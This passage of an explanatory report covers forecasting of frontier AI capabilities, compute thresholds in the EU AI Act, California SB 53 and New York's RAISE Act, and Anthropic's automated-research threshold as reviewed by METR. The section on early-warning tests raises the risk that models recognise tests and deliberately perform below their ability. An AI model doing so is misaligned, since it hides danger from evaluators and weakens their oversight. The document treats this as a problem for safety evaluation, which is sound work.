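S is a short list of numbers that describes a model's general abilities. The constants θ and ν depend on the model's family and reflect how efficiently its developer turns compute (C) into ability. β and a depend on the task, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the score between 0 and 1. To find S, Ruan and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. For 77 models from 21 families, one such combination accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in standard benchmark scores,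 and three accounted for about 97%.

They usually fitted the second equation to the 47 weaker models, which were trained with up to 8.4 × 10²² operations, and tested it on the 30 stronger ones. It predicted several of the abilities that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, in some cases from models that were barely better than chance. Predictions from compute alone had much larger errors. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024, and the curves still held when they checked them that September on 20 newer models, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. They also predicted GPT-4's performance on tests of AI agents from models that scored more than ten points lower.

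But in all these tests, S came from the stronger model's own results on standard benchmarks, so the model already had to exist. To make the forecast before training, a developer must get S from the first equation, which requires smaller models of the same family, and a new training method may amount to a new family.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by starting from release dates. They compared six methods on 38 models, fitting each method to earlier models and using it to predict the best later ones. The most accurate method predicted general ability from the release date, then the benchmark score from general ability, with a typical error of 8.2 percentage points. Replacing general ability with a rating from users' votes raised the error to 9.5 points, and using the date alone raised it to 12.5. Some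 of the test periods were only two months long, so the study provides little evidence about longer forecasts.

"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" predicted that by January 2026 the best AI agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the forecast was close but probably a little high. The forecasts of dates were much less precise. The best guess for when agents would match experts on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, was December 2026, but the 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide for a developer to use in scheduling a safeguard.

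Pimpale and colleagues also cite earlier work by Owen, who could predict the average BIG-Bench score but not the scores on individual tasks, which matter more for capability thresholds.

### Revealing an ability by fine-tuning

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tackled the hardest case, in which all existing models still perform at chance. They noticed that if they trained small models on examples of a task, the ability appeared at a higher loss, and therefore in weaker models. More examples moved that point further. They described performance with a line that is flat and then rises:

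performance = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing, A is the rate of improvement, and E is the loss at which the ability begins to appear. With D training examples, E follows the curve

E(D) = k × (ln D)^γ + c

where k, γ and c are constants. The researchers fitted both equations together to fine-tuned models. They then reduced D to the handful of examples that a user might put in a prompt, which gave the point at which an ordinary model should acquire the ability.

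Snell and colleagues fitted the curves to versions of a 3-billion-parameter model saved at different stages of training, and checked the predictions on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss at which the ability appears was within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural) of the true one. They then left out the later versions to measure how early the method would have worked. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, they could predict the ability from models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model that had it. The factor was 3.9 for school mathematics, 2.3 for judging grammar and 1.9 for commonsense questions.

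An error of 0.1 nats can be large for bigger models. Snell and colleagues also predicted when models like Llama 2 would begin to solve a hard set of programming problems. They predicted this would happen at about 325 billion parameters, 0.15 nats beyond the largest Llama 2, which has 70 billion. At that rate, an error of 0.1 nats changes the predicted model size by a factor of between two and three. To predict a dangerous capability this way, the developer would also have to fine-tune models on examples of the dangerous task, which is itself risky.

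### Extrapolating rare behaviours

A finished model may do something dangerous so rarely that testers never see it. Developers typically test hundreds or thousands of queries, while users send billions a day. If a model gives harmful instructions once in 100,000 answers, a test of 1,000 answers has a 99% chance of finding none, but a million answers will almost certainly include some.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured the probability p that each test query would produce the harmful answer, even if the model refused nearly every time. The researchers converted p into a score, −ln(−ln p). For the riskiest queries, this score should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries, so they fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

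Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a p of one in 9 million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a p of one in 3,000. Then −ln p has halved, from 16 to 8. If it halves again with every tenfold increase in queries, it will be 4 for the riskiest of 10,000, which means a p of 1.8%, and 2 for the riskiest of 100,000, which means 14%. A test of 1,000 queries can therefore predict a serious problem even if nothing happened during the test.

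Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, with requests for instructions on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, which extrapolated to up to 900 times as many queries as they started with, the average error for the riskiest query was a factor of about 50. The method also assumes that real queries resemble the test queries, but attackers adapt. And it only predicts how risk changes as people use the same model more, so it can't be used to predict the next model's risks.

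### From benchmark scores to harm

A good score on a reasoning test doesn't establish that a model can plan, use tools or carry out a long task, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. Test scores can also understate the danger, because several moderate abilities may be enough for a dangerous task when someone combines them in a suitable workflow.

The most direct evidence comes from trials that compare people who have a model's help with people who don't. The difference between the two groups is called uplift. Such trials can take months, so *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes estimating a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores:

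U = β₁ × BM₁ + β₂ × BM₂ + … + βₙ × BMₙ

Each BM is a benchmark score, and each β is the uplift associated with one point on that benchmark. Developers would then need to run a new trial only as a spot check or when the estimate exceeded a set limit.

The proposal is sensible but untested, and it needs more data than anyone is likely to have soon. Each trial of a model gives one value of U, so researchers would need at least ten trials to estimate ten coefficients, and many more to estimate them well. Models also tend to improve on most benchmarks at once, which makes it hard to tell which improvement raised the uplift. If developers later train directly for one of the benchmarks, its score may rise without any change in uplift.

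### Early-warning tests

An early-warning test avoids some of these predictions by measuring something easier than the dangerous task, such as a simpler version of the whole task or some of its steps. For the ten-step task above, a developer could set an alert at 75% accuracy per step, when a model would complete the whole task only 5.6% of the time. At that level, 20 attempts at the whole task would have a 31% chance of producing no successes. To know how much margin the alert provides, the developer must still know how fast step accuracy rises with compute. Anthropic couldn't establish this kind of relation for its sixfold margin.

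Testers should report each step separately, because an average can hide a step that the model usually fails. Suppose a model does nine steps of a task with 99% accuracy and the tenth with 5%. Its average is 90%, but it completes the task less than 5% of the time. If the next model does the tenth step with 90% accuracy, the average rises only to 98%, while the chance of completing the task rises to 82%. An alert should therefore depend mainly on the hardest step.

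This works only if the testers know which step is hardest for a model. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest programming problems, and Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. If a new model can do the dangerous task but still fails the supposedly easier test, the alert never fires. Testers can reduce this risk by using several kinds of easier task and regularly checking whether models still pass them in the expected order.

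The alert can also fail if a model recognises a test and performs worse than it could, and models increasingly recognise tests. If stronger models do so more reliably, their scores will fall further below their real ability, and the trend in test results may flatten while the danger grows. Tests of single steps could be harder to recognise, because a single step may look more like ordinary work than a complete attack does.

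Signals from inside the model might help, since they don't depend on its answers. The internal mechanism for an ability sometimes forms before the ability shows in behaviour, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests monitoring for such mechanisms during training. The evidence so far is discouraging. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tested internal signals on 466 training runs of small networks that can suddenly learn a rule. Alarms based on a single signal also went off in runs where the ability never appeared. Adding information about the training set-up reduced these false alarms, but that information became misleading when the researchers changed the conditions, and reliability estimates from one set of conditions didn't carry over to another.

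### Better results without new training

Early-warning tests can also fail because people find better ways to use a model after the developer has tested it. Pimpale and colleagues got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to solve about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with a simple set of tools and prompts, while another team got 62.2% from the same model. Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to reach 90% around March 2026 with the best methods, but only in January 2028 with the simple one, so a developer that tests with the simple method could be 22 months late in detecting that level of ability.

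More computation at the time of use can have a similar effect. Model C in the table gets each step right 75% of the time and completes the ten-step task 5.6% of the time. Suppose it can check its work reliably and retry each failed step once. Its accuracy per step rises to 94%, and it completes the task 52% of the time. With three attempts per step, it completes the task 85% of the time. The gain would be smaller in practice, because a model often repeats its mistakes or fails to notice them. But a developer that tested only single attempts would badly underestimate the danger.

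Tests on small models may not show how much such methods will help large ones. Wei and colleagues reported that asking a model to reason step by step helped only models trained with more than about 10²³ operations. Ruan and colleagues could predict how much this technique would help stronger models from results on weaker ones. But nobody can test a technique that doesn't exist yet on weaker models. The elicitation gap in the safety-margin formula must therefore include an allowance for future methods, which a developer has to estimate by judgment.

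### How far ahead the predictions have held

| What researchers predicted | Longest successful forecast | Error | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's loss | 10,000 times the compute | Very small | Same training methods |
| GPT-4's programming scores | 1,000 times the compute | Small for most groups of problems | Smaller models sometimes succeed |
| Scores of stronger models from simpler benchmarks | Models released up to four months later | Much smaller than with compute alone | The stronger model already exists |
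| Best benchmark scores from release dates | Mostly a matter of months | 8 to 10 points with the best two methods | Progress continues as before |
| The point at which an ability appears | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute | Up to 0.1 nats | Fine-tuning examples are available |
| Rare harmful answers | 900 times as many queries | A factor of about 50 on average | Same model, similar queries |
| Real-world harm from benchmark scores | None shown | Unknown | Enough human trials |

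The fifth row is closest to what a safety policy needs, since it concerns an ability that no model has yet. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a factor of 4.3 is about a year's growth and a factor of 1.9 is less than six months'. That much warning would be enough for a safeguard that takes a few months to prepare, but not for security that takes two years to build. A single new model may also use far more than four times the compute of the last one, and then the forecast wouldn't cover it.

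Even this may be optimistic for current models. Snell and colleagues studied models that are small by today's standards, and their forecasts didn't cover reinforcement learning or new tools. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), researchers had not tested earlier forecasting methods on hard reasoning benchmarks such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming.

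On this evidence, a forecast could support the safety argument that METR's template requires before each larger training run, but only if the run uses two to four times the compute and the same methods. For a larger run or a new training method, the developer would need to have safeguards ready before training starts and test the model repeatedly during training.

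## Do legal thresholds based on training compute survive a change in the trend?

Lawmakers in the EU, California and New York chose training compute as a simpler trigger because they can't train small models to forecast what a large one will do, and they don't know the methods of the companies they write rules for.

A developer can estimate a model's training compute in advance. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, so training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. An outsider who knows the hardware can make a similar estimate. If 10,000 chips can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at 40% of capacity for 90 days, they do about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that developers allocate compute well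 in advance, so under its guidelines the EU expects them to foresee crossing the threshold and to notify the European Commission, if necessary while they are still planning the run.

California's law lists similar advantages. When the state reviews its threshold each year, officials must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law applies to it, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A test for dangerous capabilities does badly on all three criteria.

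### The present thresholds

The EU has the lowest threshold. Under the current text of its AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and is classed as a model with systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (European Commission, *Article 51*). The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, according to *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024). The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can inspect models, restrict access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

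The Commission can also classify a smaller model as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) notes that only one of the criteria for such a decision concerns compute.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and gives smaller companies lighter duties. New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Hochul thought it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", so legislators agreed to change it before she signed it in December 2025. The amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same threshold as California's law. A 2023 order by President Biden required developers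 to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

| Law | Training compute | Main duties | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ operations | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | The Commission, "when necessary" |
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days; with revenue over $500 million, also publish and follow a safety framework | The legislature, with yearly advice |
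| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Similar to California's, but with 72 hours to report incidents | The legislature, with yearly advice from 2028 |

In all three laws, training compute mostly determines which developers have to look for dangers. What a developer must do about a particular danger depends on what it finds and, in the two US states, also on the framework it has written.

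### What the thresholds assume

The laws are based on the assumptions that models trained with more compute are more capable and that more capable models are more dangerous. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) reasons that progress comes mostly from scaling, so the most advanced models at any time are generally those trained with the most compute.

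This was a fair description until about 2024. But Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. GPT-5 still scores about 12 points higher on the ECI. A compute threshold set between the two would have covered only GPT-4.5, the weaker model.

Reinforcement learning is one reason a compute threshold can miss a capable model. The laws in California and New York explicitly count it towards the total, but it can add a lot of capability for little compute. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then spends another 10% on reinforcement learning, the share Epoch AI estimated for o3. The total is 9.9 × 10²⁵, just below the 10²⁶ threshold, although the model may have gained as much capability as it would have from a far larger pretraining run.

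Other companies can also modify a finished model by fine-tuning it, which typically takes less than 1% of the pretraining compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model can acquire much of the large model's ability without repeating the large model's training run. The first version of New York's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025) covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The amended act dropped this clause, and SB 53 has no equivalent. SB 53's list of what counts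 toward its compute threshold doesn't mention the compute used to train the larger model.

Finally, people can use more computation when they run a model. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing rules and finds none that imposes a duty based on this computation. The philosopher Toby Ord warned in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that extra computation at this stage could make a model below a threshold as powerful as those above it. He added that a model's gains level off until researchers find ways to use more computation, so someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual amount might waste most of it.

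### A fixed threshold over five years

Better algorithms gradually reduce the compute needed for any given ability. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold improvement each year (plausible range about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold). Epoch AI's later work on the ECI gave a higher but broadly consistent rate.

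Suppose the largest training run in year 0 uses 2 × 10²⁵ operations, close to the usual estimate for GPT-4, and that this figure grows fourfold a year. Suppose also that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and that a dangerous ability would take 10²⁷ operations with the algorithms of year 0.

| Year | Largest training run | Compute needed for the dangerous ability | Thresholds that cover the smallest dangerous model |
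|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | No such model exists |
| 1 | 8 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | No such model exists |
| 2 | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ only |
| 4 | 5.1 × 10²⁷ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ only |
| 5 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | Neither |

The largest run produces the ability after about 1.6 years. Half a year later, a developer can build a model with the same ability with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so California's law does not apply to it. The EU's threshold covers every such model for 2.6 years.

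The same thresholds also cover models that are further and further behind the leaders. In year 0, a model at the EU's threshold has half as much training compute as the largest model. In year 5, it has about one two-thousandth as much, but its developer has the same duties. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months. California's threshold is becoming outdated too. In March 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* still described 10²⁶ as above the frontier, but four months later xAI released Grok 4, which took an estimated five times that much compute to train.

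A faster trend widens the gap. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, the largest training run would produce the dangerous ability after 13 months, with about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. Even the first dangerous model would be below the threshold in California and New York. The EU's threshold would cover all such models for only 11 months after that.

The table probably exaggerates how quickly small developers catch up, because some algorithmic gains appear only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found. But it leaves out distillation, which could let them catch up sooner.

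### Export limits on fast computers

The United States has had legal limits on computing power before. Exporters needed a licence to sell fast computers to some countries, partly because buyers could use them to design nuclear weapons. In the 1990s, the government expressed the limit in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second.

In 1995, a Stanford study for the government forecast that computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be so widely available by 1997 that nobody could control their export. The Clinton administration relied on this study when it relaxed the export limits. In 1998, Congress's audit office, the General Accounting Office (GAO), found that the study lacked empirical evidence for its conclusion and had not assessed what countries of concern could do with such computers.

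For military buyers in countries such as China and Russia, the US export limit on computers was 2,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) until 1999. The government then raised it five times in two and a half years, reaching 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002. Even this was sometimes too slow. Some increases had to wait six months for congressional review, and during one of these waits Apple released a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, that exceeded the old limit.

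The GAO concluded in December 2000 that the system was ineffective. Buyers could link many slower computers, none of which needed a licence, into a cluster faster than the limit allowed. The auditors considered MTOPS an outdated measure. In 2002, they reported that the government still needed a more thorough analysis to justify its increases to the limit.

In April 2006, the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance". The new measure counts high-precision calculations and gives vector processors, a type used in some supercomputers, three times as much weight as ordinary ones. The department set the limit at 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second and had raised it to 29 trillion by 2018. The new measure may have ranked computers more sensibly, but computers on the market kept exceeding the limit.

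Clusters made the export limit ineffective because it applied to single machines, while buyers cared about total computing power. AI laws have a similar weakness, since they count the computation used to train one model, but its abilities may also come from a larger model or from computation when the model runs. An outdated number does less harm in the AI laws because a model that crosses a compute threshold mainly gets more scrutiny, while the export limit determined whether a company needed a licence for a sale.

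### A first filter

Critics and defenders of compute thresholds agree that compute is a poor measure of risk. The researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and fixed thresholds "shortsighted". Koessler and colleagues, who support compute thresholds, call compute a "very imperfect proxy" and argue that it should never be used to decide whether a developer may proceed with a risky activity. They would use it only to select models for closer examination. Heim and Koessler also defend it as a first filter of this kind.

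This defence works well against the complaint that thresholds cover too many harmless models, because further tests can show that a model needs no special safeguards. These false alarms burden developers less in California than in the EU, where the duties are more demanding.

It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because a model that the filter misses may get no further tests at all. The best reply comes from Pilz, Heim and Brown, who argued in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that developers with the most compute usually discover a new capability first, so society has some time to prepare before others can afford it. In the table, that time is half a year under California's threshold and 2.6 years under the EU's. The reply therefore depends on how fast algorithms improve, and half a year is too short to prepare many defences.

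Some governance proposals would restrict compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers need compute to develop better algorithms, so such restrictions might slow the erosion of thresholds. Current laws don't have this effect because none of them limits how much compute a developer may use.

The EU can classify smaller models individually, but to do so in time, officials or scientists must notice a dangerous model that nobody was required to report. California has no equivalent power. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the exclusion of models below the compute threshold among the changes legislators made to reduce opposition. SB 53 includes a finding that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

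### Raise the number or lower it?

Updating a threshold is hard because the two errors call for opposite changes. In the example, lawmakers would have to multiply a threshold of 10²⁵ by four each year to keep covering only the leading models, but divide it by three each year to keep covering the same level of ability. After three years, the first threshold would be 6.4 × 10²⁶ and the second 3.7 × 10²³, which differ by a factor of more than 1,700.

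The laws' definitions support raising the threshold. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and California's yearly review is supposed to keep the law aimed at models "at the frontier". But if the threshold rose to follow these definitions, more and more models with a given dangerous ability would go uncovered. An automatic increase would also depend on how fast compute grows. If the threshold started at half the size of the largest training run and rose fourfold a year while the largest run only doubled, the two would be equal after a year, and the threshold would then cover no models.

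In the EU, political pressure has also been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision along with a way for providers to rebut the classification. In a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposed regular reviews and continuing assessment by regulators and experts. As of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to an update, and the text in force at the end of July still had the original threshold.

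California's legislators considered a faster procedure in an earlier version of SB 53, which would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Under the final version, the Department of Technology can only send recommendations to the legislature, and any change would need a new law. The department stopped accepting public comments for its first review on 1 June 2026, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, and its report is due by 1 January 2027.

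Lawmakers have been more willing to combine compute with money. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York originally defined large developers by their spending on compute, but replaced that test with California's revenue threshold of $500 million. Revenue is easy to check, and using it spares small companies the heavier duties, but it is a poor indicator of how dangerous a model is. A Michigan bill would drop the compute threshold and cover any company that spent at least $100 million in a year and $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. Spending thresholds would weaken over time as compute thresholds do, because the cost of a given ability also falls.

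No law has adopted the proposals that address computation at use time. Ord suggested keeping a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and adding a lower one, such as 10²⁴, for models whose further training lets them benefit from a lot of computation at use time. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a single measure, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and use-time compute. If use-time compute had half the weight, using 100 times as much of it would count the same as ten times as much training compute. This measure might track capability better, but a developer can't know before training how much computation its users will buy. It does know whether it plans to train a reasoning model, so it could tell in advance whether the lower threshold would apply. But a lower threshold would also cover many more developers, which is the opposite of what France and Germany asked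 for.

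## What happened when a policy's trigger was itself a faster trend?

One threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, unlike most triggers, is triggered by a faster trend. Anthropic declared on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. METR had studied the company's internal data over the previous three months, and METR and Anthropic had described the same near-doubling of progress in noticeably different terms.

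### The threshold for automated research

Under version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 2026, Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. The first is for its models to be able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. The second is "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which has three conditions. Anthropic must "observe or expect" overall capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate. Automated research or engineering, rather than more staff or compute, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Further acceleration must also seem likely if the trend continues.

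The new rate must be double the earlier rate under two definitions. The first is the rate Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to research. The second is the fastest rate it has observed over at least three generations of models while AI contributed little. Requiring three generations prevents one unusually good model from raising the baseline so much that the threshold becomes too high to reach.

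The July revision also specified that AI would not meet the threshold by merely offsetting a slowdown elsewhere. Suppose slower growth in compute would halve the rate of progress without AI, and AI restores the old rate. AI is then doubling the pace, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic excluded this case because the slowdown might keep cancelling out AI's contribution. It wants the threshold to mark the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

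### Why doubling progress takes more than doubling productivity

In the policy's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute rises ninefold. At double that rate, it would rise 81-fold. If compute still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years. The company must therefore triple its rate of algorithmic progress to double the overall rate. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, estimates that algorithmic progress would have to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

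Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so faster researchers alone don't speed up algorithmic progress by the same factor. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas model, a standard formula in economics, and gives the two inputs equal weight:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × compute for experiments)

With the same compute for experiments, tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for a smaller contribution from AI and gives a range of four to nine. She then raises her estimate to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. By ten times the labour, she means that each researcher does ten days' work in a day, which is worth more than having ten times as many staff. Anthropic employees have informally reported that the company's internal models speed them up by a factor of about 12.

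Under the same formula, doubling researchers' productivity would make algorithmic progress only 1.4 times as fast and overall progress 1.2 times as fast. Effective compute would then rise about 14-fold in a year instead of 81-fold.

Productivity is much easier to observe than progress. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, assumed that the new code was as good as the old and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, although some of his colleagues disagree. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research considered it very unlikely that the models of that time sped up all technical work fourfold.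 Under Cotra's formula, even a fourfold speed-up would make progress only 1.5 times as fast.

### The August risk report

METR (2026) had already reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February report in May and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, its coarse questions and their framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. It also thought Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

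The next report, published in August, ran to 186 pages. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was glad that it disclosed so much, some of it alarming. Anthropic wrote that AI was significantly speeding up its research, but that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE reported that the company was "less confident in this assessment" than before. One reason, according to Benzinga (2026), was that models had begun to saturate the company's most concrete tests.

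METR received a private version of the report, which was less reassuring. Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low. It added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the figures for one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

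METR published its conclusions on 5 November in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

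Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell a factor of 1.97 from a factor of 2. The uncertainty interval around METR's later estimate from benchmark scores was wider than the old rate itself. "Less than a factor of 2" was true of the central estimate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that the company was still some way below the threshold.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

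The second report of 5 November was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing the data.

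METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion applied only to well-specified tasks, and METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) reported more broadly that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

The main public evidence was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

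METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably influenced the first part of the speed-up, in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding is directly relevant to the policy's third condition, but Anthropic redacted the analysis supporting the finding.

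METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although even describing some of that evidence would have revealed what Anthropic wanted to protect. METR warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

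The size of the acceleration surprised people who followed the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, and pointed out that six weeks earlier Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the document on the model's abilities and risks published with its release).

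### Three filings and a system card

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to tell investors about the risks in a prospectus. In the first version, dated 26 October, the company warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred".

Anthropic stated in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It also changed its warning about late recognition, now acknowledging that it had previously failed to identify such an acceleration until afterwards. It still had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

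In *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, a Chinese news report on the amendment, 杨 (2026) notes that the company based this on internal estimates and expectations for future models. Anthropic also said it had no plan for safely letting Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if this became technically possible. It was considering changing its policy to preserve human control.

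The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic wrote that the model did not seem close to replacing all of the company's researchers, and that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The company promised to publish more soon on overall trends in acceleration.

The next day, Anthropic filed a second amendment saying it had now determined that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and expressly not on observations of current models. It removed the sentence about not having designated any current model but kept the admission about late recognition. The company was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications". Two days later, Zinner could find no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages, so anyone who didn't follow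 the stock-market filings could easily have missed the decision.

The system card and the filing are consistent, since the card is about one model and the filing is about the company's future progress. The second route to the threshold concerns a change between models, so assessing a single model can't show whether Anthropic has met it.

### Twice as fast as what?

The policy requires a doubling in "AI aggregate capabilities", but it doesn't specify whether this means Anthropic's models or everyone's. METR's figure was 1.9 for Anthropic's models and 1.4 for everyone's. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

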